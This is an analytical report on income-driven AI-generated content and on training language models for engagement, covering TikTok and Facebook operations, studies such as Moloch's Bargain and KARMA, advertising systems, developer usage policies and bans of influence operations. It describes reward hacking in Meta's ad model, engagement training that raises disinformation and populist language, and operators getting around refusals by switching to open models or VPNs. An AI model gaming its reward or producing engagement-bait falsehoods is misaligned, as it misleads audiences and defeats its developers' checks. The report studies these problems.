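By 2025, many operators had moved to video. *Agentic AI Accounts* (Stanusch, Degeling and colleagues, 2025), a later study by AI Forensics, followed 354 TikTok accounts that posted almost only AI material. About two-thirds of the accounts were created that year, and about two-thirds posted slight variations on a single theme. Together the accounts had 43,798 posts and more than 4.5 billion views. They published only 9,898 of those posts during the month of monitoring, though AI Forensics' *Prompt, Upload, Repeat* (2025) can give the impression that all of them came from that month.

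Stanusch and colleagues estimate from the list prices of video generators that 10,289 of the videos cost between $8,100 and $25,800 in total to make, or about $0.80 to $2.50 each. An operator whose video fails loses a couple of dollars, much less than the Kenyan writers risked on an article.

Posting more didn't help much by itself. The correlation between an account's number of new posts and its views was 0.20, so differences in posting explain about 4% of the variation in views. A few hits brought in most of the audience. None of the ten accounts with the most uploads was among the ten with the most views.

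TikTok's own payments reached few of these accounts. Its scheme requires 10,000 followers, 100,000 views in 30 days and videos of at least a minute, but most of the AI videos lasted five to eight seconds. Only 13% of posts qualified. Some operators met the length rule with minimal effort. One video runs past a minute by showing two versions, apparently generated from the same prompt, of a 35-second story in which children fall into a hole and a cat rescues them.

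Others earned money from people who wanted to do the same. Thirty-eight accounts advertised AI tools or courses in their profiles. One of these tools, Yapper, offers ready-made prompts alongside example videos, some with their view counts, so beginners can start from prompts already selected for getting views. Twelve accounts carried advertisements or sponsored posts. Two of those had switched to promoting health supplements, and their views fell steeply.

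### Anger as a product

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *The devout Muslim making a living from Islamophobic AI slop* (2026) gives the clearest case of someone making hostile posts purely for income. A man in Pakistan ran Britain Today, a Facebook page with 192,000 followers that attacked Muslims and immigrants. He also ran accounts that shared verses from the Quran. One AI video, in which a fake Keir Starmer in Islamic dress calls Britain a Muslim country, got around 400,000 views on Facebook and Instagram. The man said the page earned him about $1,500 a month through Meta's payment scheme.

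One creator had paid others to teach him and had watched tutorials. In a tutorial he sent to reporters, which shows the whole process, the operator asks Google's Gemini for trending news and pastes the summary into the video editor CapCut, which generates a video from it. The operator then has ChatGPT make the thumbnail. The creator also mentioned Grok and Google's image generator Whisk, and he copied clips of protests from other platforms.

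The reward led him to publish attacks on his own religion, whether or not he understood them. When a reporter confronted him, he said his English was too poor to understand the posts. "I just knew that I was getting views," he told her. The Bureau doubts that he could have missed the visual clues. Meta removed the accounts.

*Hate for profit* (2025), from the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, describes a network run from Sri Lanka, with more than 100 Facebook pages and groups and over 1.6 million followers. It posted anti-migrant material, often AI-generated, seemingly for profit alone. Geeth Sooriyapura, the influencer at its centre, claims to have earned $300,000 from his pages, according to Tamil Guardian's *Sri Lankan influencer cashes in on UK anti-migrant disinformation*. He also sells lessons in making money, so he has a reason to exaggerate.

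He chose his subject deliberately. DeSmog's *Sri Lankan ‘Grifters’ Pumping Out AI ‘Energy Policy Rage Bait’* (2026) quotes him as saying that he targets old people because they are the ones who don't like immigrants. DeSmog found Sri Lankan operators applying the same approach to British energy policy.

The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2025) found AI videos on TikTok that called migrants "invaders" or showed violence against people in small boats. The most popular had nearly 4 million views. In May 2026, a BBC investigation described by the Sri Lankan Daily Mirror (2026) found dozens of linked Facebook and Instagram accounts with AI videos that portrayed Britain as ruined by immigration and Islam. One page claimed to be based in Yorkshire, but someone in Sri Lanka reportedly ran it.

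### How much of the output is hostile?

These cases show that people make hostile AI posts for money and that some of the posts reach millions. We can't infer from them how common such posts are, because the reporters went looking for hostile posts specifically.

The best available evidence on the mix of content is the TikTok study by Stanusch and colleagues, who collected accounts first and classified them afterwards. Of the 383 accounts they identified, eight (2%) specialised in an antisemitic trend. Another 22 specialised in scenes of young women in crowded metro carriages, and some of these scenes appear to show sexual assault. Almost a third of all the accounts posted sexualised images of women or girls. The researchers also found anti-immigrant videos and false news reports, but they give no overall share for hostile posts.

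The ten most-watched accounts mostly specialised in cute, sensational or odd videos, such as talking toddlers, animals, animated food and shocking stories. They collected about 346 million views in a month, and none was mainly political or anti-immigrant. The account with the most uploads posted fake news footage, 374 videos in a month, but it wasn't in the top ten by views.

Figures for three of the most troubling accounts allow a rough check on whether hostility or alarm paid better per video:

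| Account's main content | Views | Videos | Views per video |
|---|---|---|---|
| False news reports | 85.4 million | 1,333 | 64,000 |
| Anti-immigrant and election videos | 8.4 million | 109 | 77,000 |
| Antisemitic videos | almost 1.5 million | 23 | 65,000 |
| All 354 monitored accounts | over 4.5 billion | 43,798 | 103,000 |

All three accounts averaged fewer views per video than the sample as a whole. However, a few enormous hits raised the sample's average a lot, and the antisemitic account disappeared after little more than a month, so its videos had less time to collect views. Three accounts are too few to show whether hostility was the best way to win an audience on TikTok, but nothing here suggests that it was. This fits the earlier evidence that the advantage of hostile posts varies by platform.

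The sample is skewed by how the researchers found AI accounts. They set up a TikTok account in Italy, watched AI videos to the end and skipped everything else, so TikTok served them more videos like those they had just watched. They acknowledge that this probably inflated the number of accounts with sexualised women. It could also have inflated or reduced the number of hostile accounts.

Counts of political accounts aren't given as a share of any total. *Hundreds of fake pro-Trump avatars emerge on social media* (The Star, 2026) reports that The New York Times began tracking AI avatars that praise Donald Trump in January 2026 and found at least 304 TikTok accounts posting them. Some of the posts had more than 500,000 views. But TikTok had already labelled 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated by November 2025. Even if each of the 304 accounts had posted 1,000 videos, they would amount to about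 0.02% of that total. Praise for a politician also isn't necessarily hostile, and some account owners may want votes more than money.

Academic work on the subject doesn't show what fraction of AI posts are rage bait. *AI generation of rage bait* (2025), published in New Media & Society, examines how AI-generated posts made to boost engagement contribute to online abuse. It relies on digital ethnography, the close observation of particular online settings, which suits that question but can't measure how common such posts are. Stanford University's *Why we can't stop clicking on rage bait* (2025) cites Oxford University Press's finding that use of the phrase "rage bait" tripled in a year, but this measures how much people talk about rage bait and can't show the fraction either.

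There are no reliable figures for the shares of AI posts that are hostile, sentimental or merely repetitive. To measure the hostile share, researchers would need a random sample of the posts people see, a dependable way to tell which are AI-made, and a definition of hostility that different readers apply in the same way. To estimate how many of those posts people make for income, they would also need to know who runs the accounts.

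The definition is hard to apply to a single video. One video in the BBC investigation, with more than 1.3 million views, shows an elderly British man crying over his pension. It is as sentimental as the starving figures of 2024, but it appeared on a page that blames immigrants for the country's decline. Someone who classified the video without looking at the whole page might call it sad and miss the hostility.

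Accounts also change what they post. The Independent reported that many of the accounts posting racist AI clips had previously uploaded "calming" videos of clouds or of glass being cut, so a count taken a few months earlier would have included them among the harmless accounts.

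## What happens when engagement feedback steers or trains the model itself?

The people whose accounts moved from calming videos to racist clips may not have planned the change. Someone who makes more of whatever did well last time can end up making very different videos within a few batches, even if the generative model stays the same.

### Steering without retraining

Suppose an operator publishes 100 posts, five of them hostile, and each hostile post gets twice as much engagement as an ordinary one. If an ordinary post gets 1 unit of engagement, the 95 ordinary posts get 95 units in total and the five hostile ones get 10. If the operator then divides the next batch between the two kinds in proportion to engagement, hostile posts make up 10/105 of it, or about 9.5%.

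If h is the hostile share and r is what a hostile post earns relative to an ordinary one, each round turns h into

h × r ÷ (h × r + 1 − h)

This multiplies the odds of a hostile post by r. The odds start at 5 to 95, and five doublings bring them to 160 to 95, a share of about 63%. Other values of r give very different results:

| Hostile share after | r = 2 | r = 1.14 | r = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
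| Start | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Round 1 | 9.5% | 5.7% | 3.8% |
| Round 2 | 17% | 6.4% | 2.9% |
| Round 3 | 30% | 7.2% | 2.2% |
| Round 4 | 46% | 8.2% | 1.6% |
| Round 5 | 63% | 9.2% | 1.2% |

The value 1.14 matches the gain in clicks that Rasmussen and colleagues found for headlines negative about an out-group. At that rate, hostile posts would become the majority after 23 rounds. The value 0.75 is roughly the ratio of what the anti-immigrant TikTok account earned per video to the average for all the AI accounts in the same study. At 0.75, the operator follows the same rule, and hostility nearly disappears.

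The calculation leaves out luck. If each post has a 5% chance of being hostile, an operator who starts with 20 posts has a 36% chance of making no hostile posts, which leaves her with nothing hostile to repeat. If she makes one and it goes viral, she may greatly overestimate how well hostile posts do. The calculation also keeps r fixed. If hostile posts earn less as they become more common, as in some of the economic models, the drift stops once a hostile post earns no more than any other.

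On Chirper.ai, a social network whose users are all AI agents, the drift would usually go the other way. Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, analysed 7 million posts by 32,000 of these agents and found that 31% of the agents had posted something toxic. About 80% of the agents with toxic posts got slightly more engagement on their non-toxic ones. This is weak evidence about human audiences, but it shows that r can be below 1.

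Some companies have automated this kind of selection. *Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (2026) describes a system that uses past advertising tests and a language model to write and rank new adverts. It then shows a limited number to real users and moves traffic away from the weak ones during the test. A ranked list of 30 candidates included five of the six adverts that outperformed the best human-written one.

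*Let AI Entertain You* (2023) describes a similar approach that the neighbourhood social network Nextdoor used for its email subject lines. A language model wrote several versions, and a reward model, trained on users' past interactions to score outputs, picked the one users would probably like best. Without the reward model, even extensive work on the prompts didn't consistently produce more engaging text. Nextdoor also prompted the language model to summarise or refine what a user had written, which helped keep out made-up content.

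All these methods choose from what the model already writes. Training changes what it tends to write, so the operator no longer has to pick out the most engaging outputs each time.

### Training on a simulated audience

The most widely quoted experiment of this kind, *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), used no real engagement. El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each with about 8 billion parameters. They trained each model separately for three tasks: writing sales pitches from Amazon product descriptions, campaign statements from the biographies of congressional candidates, and social media posts from news articles. The prompt for the posts included instructions to aim for as many likes as possible while staying faithful to the facts.

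OpenAI's GPT-4o mini simulated the audience. For each article, the model being trained wrote two posts, and GPT-4o mini chose between them 20 times, each time in the role of a different character. It also wrote that character's thoughts about both posts. The paper's two sample characters are Dorothy from the film *The Wizard of Oz* and the embittered actor from *Galaxy Quest*.

El and Zou then used these choices in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they discarded the losing post and trained the model to reproduce the winning one, along with the reasoning it had written beforehand. Their other method, text feedback, did the same but also trained the model to predict what all 20 characters had written. In simplified form, training with text feedback tries to reduce

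error in reproducing the winning post + error in predicting the 20 comments

The idea is that a vote shows only which post won, while a comment may show which part of it helped or hurt.

Both methods produced small gains. When Qwen was trained with text feedback, the simulated audience preferred its posts to the untrained version's 57.5% of the time. For Llama, the figure was 52.4%. Qwen's win rate is 7.5 percentage points above an even split, which El and Zou call a 7.5% engagement boost. It doesn't mean the posts got 7.5% more likes.

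They then had GPT-4o check the posts for two kinds of harm:

| Share of posts flagged | Untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation, Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Disinformation, Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |
| Unsafe encouragement, Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| Unsafe encouragement, Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |

Qwen's rise from 1.66% to 4.79% is the 188.6% increase in disinformation that El and Zou report in their abstract. In a test set of 1,024 articles, that is about 49 flagged posts instead of 17. The same training reduced Llama's flagged posts from about 80 to 57, which is still more than Qwen produced after training.

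"Disinformation" also has a narrow meaning here. A post counts if it contains numbers or other quantitative claims that weren't in the prompt. In one example, from Qwen or Llama after text feedback, the post says a bombing killed 80 people when the article said at least 78. That error matters in a news report, but an invented quotation without a number wouldn't count. When people reviewed 20 posts for this check, they agreed with GPT-4o on 18. That is reassuring about the obvious cases, but 20 posts are too few to establish an error rate as low as the rates in the table.

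El and Zou repeated everything with a different simulated audience. Instead of playing characters, GPT-4o mini received only an age, a sex, a level of education, a level of income, and whether the person lived in a city or the countryside. These are the average changes across both models and both training methods:

| Flagged behaviour | Audience of characters | Audience of demographic profiles |
|---|---|---|
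| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | +29.1% | +18.0% |
| Populist language in campaign statements | +9.8% | +19.3% |
| Disinformation in campaign statements | +25.4% | 0.0% |
| Unsafe encouragement in social media posts | +22.1% | −5.7% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | +71.1% | +9.2% |

Even the last figure depends on a single case, Qwen with text feedback, where disinformation in posts rose by 77.4%. Disinformation fell in the other three combinations of model and method.

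The second run also gives a rough idea of how much these rates vary by chance. Before any training on audience feedback, Qwen's disinformation rate was 1.66% in one set of results and 2.70% in the other, and Llama's was 7.78% and 5.86%, so differences of one or two percentage points can appear without training. Qwen's rise of 3.1 points in the first run is probably real, but Llama's fall of 2.3 points could easily be noise, and so could all the changes in unsafe encouragement. El and Zou ran each check three times, but this only measures how consistent GPT-4o is, not whether a second round of training would have the same effect.

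The increase in populist language is the most consistent result. It occurred in all eight combinations of model, method and audience, for example from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama with text feedback from the characters. Populist language is also the study's closest measure of hostility between groups. In one example, the untrained model praised a candidate as a "powerful defender of our Constitution", while the trained model attacked the other side, describing the "radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". But the check also counts phrases such as "fight for the people", which don't necessarily attack anyone in particular, so we can't tell how much of the increase is hostility.

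El and Zou tested only the sales pitches on people. They showed 49 pairs of pitches to 38 participants, who chose the trained Llama's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%). GPT-4o mini's choices had predicted a similar advantage. The statistical test overstates the precision because it treats the 925 answers as independent, although they come from only 38 people and 49 products. Still, the result suggests that training a model with a simulated audience can make its pitches more attractive to real people. It doesn't show that people prefer invented facts, because participants didn't see the original descriptions and so couldn't tell which claims were false.

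The simulation is harder to trust for the posts and campaign statements, which nobody tested on people. GPT-4o mini had to like one of two posts without seeing the article, while someone scrolling through a feed can ignore both. As El and Zou point out, real users may also know more about the subject and punish a fabrication. Results may differ for other models too. When the researchers tried training GPT-4o mini itself, OpenAI refused the election job, and training with text feedback from the characters slightly lowered the model's win rate on social media.

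### Training on Reddit votes

*KARMA* (Scott and Roberts, 2026) used reactions from real people, drawn from about 400,000 comments in 14,000 Reddit communities. A Reddit comment's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. A comment counted as rewarding if its score was at least 40% of the score of the comment it answered. This adjusts for the size of the community, since 50 votes is a much higher score in a small forum than in a large one.

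They trained a reward model on this data to predict from a comment's text and the surrounding conversation whether the comment would be rewarding. It was right 71% of the time. They then used reinforcement learning, in which a language model writes a response, receives a score and becomes more likely to write responses that score well. A penalty kept the language model from moving too far from its starting point.

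Scott and Roberts trained six models in two ways. In one version, the models responded to ordinary chat requests and never saw Reddit text, so Reddit could influence them only through the scores. In the other, they responded to Reddit conversations. The researchers then measured toxicity (insults, threats and attacks on identity) and truthfulness on questions that invite common misconceptions. Lower toxicity scores and higher truthfulness scores (closer to zero) are better.

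| Model | Toxicity: untrained | Chat | Reddit | Truthfulness: untrained | Chat | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falcon 1B | 0.058 | 0.041 | 0.070 | −23.3 | −34.6 | −31.1 |
| Falcon 7B | 0.068 | 0.038 | 0.078 | −21.6 | −35.1 | −38.4 |
| LLaMA 8B | 0.069 | 0.070 | 0.093 | −23.0 | −36.2 | −31.0 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.095 | 0.061 | 0.028 | −17.5 | −19.4 | −5.4 |
| Pythia 1B | 0.071 | 0.053 | 0.037 | −23.2 | −37.4 | −5.4 |
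| Pythia 6.9B | 0.078 | 0.039 | 0.057 | −26.8 | −34.9 | −21.0 |

With chat requests, toxicity fell in five of the six models and hardly changed in the sixth, while truthfulness fell in all six. Scott and Roberts conclude that factuality declined in all conditions, including those where the model saw no Reddit text, and attribute the decline to the reward itself. Their table shows this decline for chat requests, but with Reddit conversations, truthfulness rose in all three Pythia models.

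That rise may not be an improvement. Pythia 1B has about 14 times as many parameters as Pythia 70M, yet after training on Reddit conversations their truthfulness scores were nearly identical, at −5.436 and −5.435. They also had two of the lowest toxicity scores in the table. Training may have damaged both models until they produced similar, uninformative text, which would contain few insults and few misconceptions. All six models got slightly worse on a general knowledge test in both versions, by at most 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1.

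Rewarding engagement doesn't always produce outrage, since most of the models trained on chat requests to win votes became less toxic. One likely reason is that votes and replies favor different comments. Reddit votes work more like likes on X, which tended to go to posts that matched people's values, except that Reddit users can also vote a comment down. An infuriating comment may get 200 angry replies and a terrible score. A reward model trained on the number of replies might therefore have made the same six models behave quite differently.

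The prompts also affected toxicity. Both versions used a reward from Reddit, but toxicity rose in both Falcon models and in LLaMA when the training prompts were Reddit conversations. Arguments give a model more opportunity to be toxic than polite requests for recipes do. An AI content operation that trains on political threads is closer to the Reddit version than to the chat version.

Small changes to the reward model can also determine whether training raises or lowers toxicity. Scott and Roberts built another reward model that also took into account each comment's community and posting time. It predicted votes 3–4% better, but training Falcon 1B on it raised toxicity from 0.058 to 0.100, while the original reward model had lowered it to 0.041. Pythia 1B's toxicity fell with both. The researchers' explanation for the poorer results is that the new reward model could predict a high score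 from the community alone, so it learned less about what makes a reply suitable.

The fall in toxicity is a counterexample to a general rule about engagement, but it doesn't show that votes reliably make models civil. Toxicity also differs from outrage. "They knew the bridge was unsafe and let people drive across it" expresses moral outrage without an insult, so a toxicity test might well miss it.

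### Advertising text trained on clicks

Companies have gone further than academic researchers in training models on real people's behavior, mostly in advertising. Meta's AdLlama is the best-documented case. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes a Meta tool that rewrites advertisers' text in several versions. Advertisers choose which versions to use, and Facebook shows more of those that perform well.

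Jiang and colleagues began with about 7 million pairs of old adverts that were the same except for their main text. This matters because a puppy in the picture may get more clicks than anything in the text. From the pairs they trained a reward model that gives each text a score, using the formula

probability that text A gets more clicks than text B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score A − score B))

When two advert texts have equal scores, the reward model gives each a 50% chance of getting more clicks than the other. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring text's chance to 73%. On new pairs, the model picked the text with more clicks only 57% of the time, so an advert's text is a weak predictor of how many clicks it will get.

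Training on even this weak signal raised click rates. In a ten-week test in early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers either AdLlama or a model trained to imitate good adverts. AdLlama raised the click rate by 6.7%, from about 3.1% to 3.3%. Its users also created 18.5% more versions of their adverts, although the number of adverts stayed the same. The feedback changed both what the model wrote and how much of its writing people used.

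The main side effect was reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in the reward instead of doing the task better. After a certain point in training, the score kept rising while the text became repetitive or irrelevant. Jiang and colleagues dealt with this by using a second reward model's scores and people's judgments of a small sample to choose which version from the training run to use. They also penalised length, because the model tended to write texts that were too long. They report clicks, views and numbers of adverts, but they didn't measure whether AdLlama's claims about products were more or less accurate, so their results can't show whether it had the problem that El and Zou found in sales pitches.

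The Chinese search company Baidu has published more about accuracy. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Interactor*, describe a system that writes the longer descriptions under search adverts and has served more than 140,000 advertisers since late May 2026. Its reward combines predicted clicks with two checks by other language models, one for useful knowledge and one for consistency with the advertiser's web page. When a draft fails, the checking model writes a description of the problem, and the writing model generates a new draft.

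In tests, a baseline with the same rewards but no second attempt scored 0.73 for faithfulness to the web page, and the full system scored 0.87. When the writing model was told that it had failed but not why, faithfulness fell to 0.71. Yet the predicted click rate was between 12.3% and 12.4% in all three cases. The system could therefore make far fewer unsupported claims without losing predicted clicks. But a company that trained it only on clicks wouldn't notice if faithfulness fell from 0.87 to 0.71. Even with the full system, more than a tenth of the descriptions were inconsistent with the advertiser's page.

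*RELATE* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes another Baidu system, which rewards predicted conversions, such as purchases after a click, and penalizes factual errors, irrelevant text, exaggerated or misleading claims and overused phrases. In live use, the system raised conversions by 9.19% compared with the previous one. An empty teaser is less likely to lead to a conversion than to a click, but a false claim can still sell a product, which is presumably why the system includes the penalties.

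The closest of these systems to an ordinary social feed writes headlines. In *Generate to Explore, Select to Exploit*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model on 8 million pairs from the click logs of a platform with over 100 million daily users. They then trained a language model to write several different headlines for the same item, penalizing unfaithful ones, and a separate system chose which headline each user saw. Clicks rose by 2.57% and reading time by 0.87%.

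These figures don't show whether some headlines became angrier, and averages could hide such a change. The researchers want the set of headlines to cover readers with different interests, such as those who prefer factual headlines and those who prefer emotional ones. A system like this could learn to show outraged headlines only to readers who tend to click on them. To find out whether it does, someone would have to examine what different groups of readers see.

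### A chatbot that learned to say goodbye

Meta has also trained a chatbot on its users' reactions. Users of Meta AI can add a heart to a response, which they do for about one message in a thousand. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to predict these hearts and combined it with rewards for helpfulness and safety. They compared three versions of the chatbot on at least a million prompts each.

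| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. It also started ending conversations unprompted, because people often give a heart when they say goodbye. In the training data, messages with "bye" were twice as likely as others to get a heart. With the highest weight, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye in every message. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

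Safety scores fell as well. Users seldom give hearts to a chatbot that turns down a request, so the reward model sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals. If an AI content operation trained a model on audience reactions, the model might become more willing to write hostile posts because it had learned to refuse less, even if it hadn't learned a hostile style. Han and colleagues included a separate safety reward to limit the drop in safety, but an operator who cares only about reach has less reason to do so.

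### What recurs, and what nobody has tested

Inaccuracy is the most common problem in these studies. Qwen's posts and the sales pitches became less accurate, and all six models that learned from votes on chat requests became less truthful. Clicks, votes and likes reward a response for how readers react to it, and readers who can't check a claim will react much the same whether it is true or false. Some of the companies therefore added accuracy as a separate reward. But inaccuracy isn't inevitable, as Baidu's advert descriptions and perhaps Llama's posts show.

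Formulaic writing is nearly as common. The goodbyes and AdLlama's repetitive text are clear examples, and two of Baidu's systems use penalties or bonuses to keep their output varied. If a creator trained a model this way, many of its posts might resemble AI slop, whatever their subject.

The evidence on hostility is weaker. Populist language rose with both of El and Zou's audiences, but GPT-4o mini simulated those audiences. In the Reddit experiment, toxicity rose or fell depending on the model and the conversations, and Meta's chatbot became friendlier. None of these studies trained a model on replies to political posts, where the research on ranking suggests the problem would be worst.

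Better simulations could narrow this gap. Li, Xu and colleagues, some of whom work at TikTok's owner ByteDance, trained a simulator on the histories of short-video users (*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*, 2026). It predicts whether a particular person will like, share, save, dislike or comment on an item. They used it to train a model that recommends existing items, but someone could use such a simulator to score drafts of new posts, and it would be a more realistic audience than Dorothy.

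Li and colleagues state that their simulator doesn't model how the platform distributes exposure or what other creators supply, and both could change the outcome. A recommender might show a hostile post to people who enjoy it, which would raise its reward, or it might show the post to almost no one after a few "not interested" marks. If a thousand operators trained their models on the same feedback, hostile posts might become so common that each one received less engagement. Real users might also correct an invented death toll in the replies. If the ranking favours replies, those corrections could bring the false post a larger audience.

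Only an experiment on a live platform could measure these effects together. Meta's advertising test has much of the right design, because it randomly assigned some people a click-trained model and others an ordinary one, then let them decide what to publish. A similar test with creators would give one group a model trained on likes and another a model trained on replies. Researchers would have to check the published posts for accuracy and hostility over several months, as well as count the reactions. The platform would have to accept that the experiment might show some users more hostile or false posts, and set a limit at which to stop it.

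## Who sets the goal of an AI content operation, the model's developer or the platform?

An experiment with creators on a live platform could show whether developer policy or the recommender reward has more influence on what people make, if researchers varied the two separately.

Suppose they give half the creators a permissive model and the other half a strict one that refuses most requests for hostile posts. Within each half, the platform pays some creators for likes and others for replies. After a month, the researchers count the hostile posts that each of the four equal groups has published. The figures here are invented:

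| | Permissive model | Strict model |
|---|---|---|
| Paid for likes | 100 | 80 |
| Paid for replies | 300 | 240 |

Paying for replies triples the number of hostile posts, whichever model people use. The strict model cuts the number by only a fifth, even if it refuses 80% of requests for such posts. This can happen if people make three out of four of the refused posts some other way, by rewording the request, switching models or writing by hand, so that only a quarter of the 80%, or 20%, disappears. The researchers have to count published posts because counting refusals would make the strict model look much more effective than it is.

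The answer also depends on the size of each change. A model that refused every political request would probably have more effect than one that refused only insults, and a platform that cut its reply weight from 5 to 4.9 would have almost none. A fair test would compare changes that companies might realistically make.

### What the developers forbid

Four of the main policies are OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) and Meta's *Acceptable Use Policy* for Llama 3, a model that anyone can download. They have a lot in common:

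| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta (Llama 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception, impersonation, spam | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Hostile content | Threats, harassment, defamation, hate-based violence | Hateful behaviour, discrimination, humiliating people | Hate speech, harassment, insults | Harassment, abuse, defamation |
| Political campaigning | Forbidden at scale | No ban unless deceptive | No ban unless deceptive | No specific rule |
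| Truthful, lawful posts made to provoke | No rule | No rule | No rule | No rule |

Suppose the owner of the local history account wants a caption for her photograph of the demolished station that will make readers angry at the council. All four companies forbid inventing a quotation in which the council leader laughs at the people who objected. Calling the councillors crooks may be defamation if they aren't, and OpenAI and Meta forbid defamation by name. Google's ban on "the insulting of others" seems to cover that caption even if they are crooks.

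Or she could ask for "They knocked this down for a car park. Who signed it off?" If the claim is true, none of the four policies forbids this, and it may start as long an argument as the other two. So developer policy limits how she can make readers angry, but she can still do it.

A page can also mislead even if every post is true. For example, it could report every crime committed by an immigrant and none committed by anyone else. Anthropic forbids misleading information about a group, which might cover the page as a whole, but the operator asks the model for one post at a time, and each request looks like a request for news.

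OpenAI has the strictest rule on politics. Its *Political Campaigning Restrictions* defines campaigning as messages produced at scale for or against a candidate, party or ballot measure, whether openly or by implication. A campaign may use ChatGPT to draft a speech that a person will give, but not to mass-produce posts, comments or adverts. The rule applies to all users. A page that attacks immigration without favouring any party may fall outside the definition.

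Developers have changed some of their rules. According to OpenAI's changelog, the company clarified in February 2021 that customers could not build tweet and Instagram generators. That rule would affect AI content operations far more than any ban on insults, but the current policy contains nothing like it. An older version of Anthropic's policy forbade promoting any "political candidate, party, issue or position". Anthropic later reconsidered its broad restrictions on political content, and its current rules on politics mainly concern deception, intimidation and interference with voting.

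Developer policy can also depend on platform policy. Anthropic forbids people to use its products to get around the terms of other services, so using them to evade a platform's ban also breaks Anthropic's policy. For AI agents, Anthropic specifically forbids fake likes and comments, and multiple accounts set up to avoid detection.

### Refusals and bans

When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o mini on election statements, OpenAI's system gave safety warnings, then flagged and rejected the job. At the time of their experiment, they met no comparable limit from OpenAI on training a model to sell products or attract engagement on social media.

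The refusal didn't stop the election experiment either, because El and Zou also had Qwen and Llama, open-weight models that anyone can download and retrain. OpenAI's rule kept its own model from learning to campaign, but the other two learned to and used more populist language afterwards.

In early 2024, OpenAI cut off a start-up that had built a chatbot imitating the presidential candidate Dean Phillips, according to *OpenAI banned a political chatbot developer in its first election misinformation action*. The bot's sponsor, a super PAC (an American group that can spend unlimited money on elections independently of the candidate), reportedly planned to make the same switch and try again with an open-source model.

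Developer policy probably affects casual operators more than well-funded ones, because casual operators find it harder to switch models. Retraining an open-weight model takes technical skill and suitable hardware, while the man behind the anti-Muslim page Britain Today learned his methods from tutorials. Someone like him may give up after a refusal, or at least lose time.

A company that hosts its own model can also watch how people use it. Meta's terms for its newer hosted models, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, let the company keep inputs and outputs as needed to detect violations. Llama 3's policy has bans similar to the other companies', but Meta has no such record of how people use copies on their own computers. The *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* repeats the bans on disinformation, defamation and spam, which are just as hard to enforce.

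A company that hosts a model can find groups of accounts that use it for influence operations. OpenAI reported in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned two such groups in October 2026, one from Russia and one from Iran. Antoniuk (2026) describes both in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*.

The Russian group ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Its staff in the region apparently didn't know who they were working for. The operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread far enough to draw official denials. The Iranian group invented seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles in about a dozen publications. It used ChatGPT to polish articles, write to editors and generate social media comments.

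Losing ChatGPT may not have hurt the Russian operation much. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operation mainly used the model to write internal reports for an unidentified superior. In most cases, OpenAI didn't see the operators making campaign material with its models. Unsuspecting employees seem to have written most of the fake centre's published research. OpenAI compared the two operations to those "of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

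Both groups used VPNs, which hide a user's location. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, so the Russian operators had already got around one restriction before the ban, and they may well get around the ban too. The Iranian group published articles from July 2025 to October 2026, the month OpenAI announced the ban.

Paganini (2026), in *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, reported another ban in August, against a different Russian operation that had used AI posts and a fake index of national "sovereignty". OpenAI writes in *Election information and safeguards in 2026* that its detection has kept improving since 2024. Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes using both automated checks and human review. But a list of successful bans doesn't show how many forbidden requests succeed or what operators publish afterwards.

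The bans had another benefit, though. Operators had used ChatGPT to write internal reports, which revealed aims and claimed successes that their posts alone would not have shown. Huo (2026), in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, notes that the reports gave information about campaigns that hadn't previously been attributed to Russia. OpenAI shared its findings with the authorities, which may hinder an operation more than losing a writing tool does.

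Commercial operators spread their work across several tools, which makes them harder to catch. In the Britain Today tutorial, Gemini only summarised the news, which no policy forbids, and other companies' tools did the rest, so any one developer may not have seen the whole plan. The page's owner also managed to make or find a video of a fake Keir Starmer, even though it seems to break several rules in all four policies.

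One rule in OpenAI's new policy could limit training for engagement, although it has a different purpose. It forbids customers to use OpenAI's models to produce scores, preferences or rewards for training a model meant to replace OpenAI's own. El and Zou simulated their audience with GPT-4o mini, which is cheaper than recruiting people. Someone who copied their method now would have to argue that a small model for writing posts isn't a substitute for ChatGPT, or simulate the audience with an open-weight model instead.

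### When one company owns the model and the feed

Google develops Gemini and owns YouTube. Meta develops AI models and owns Facebook and Instagram. ByteDance owns TikTok and CapCut. Kuaishou has its own AI video tool, and X and the Grok models have the same owner.

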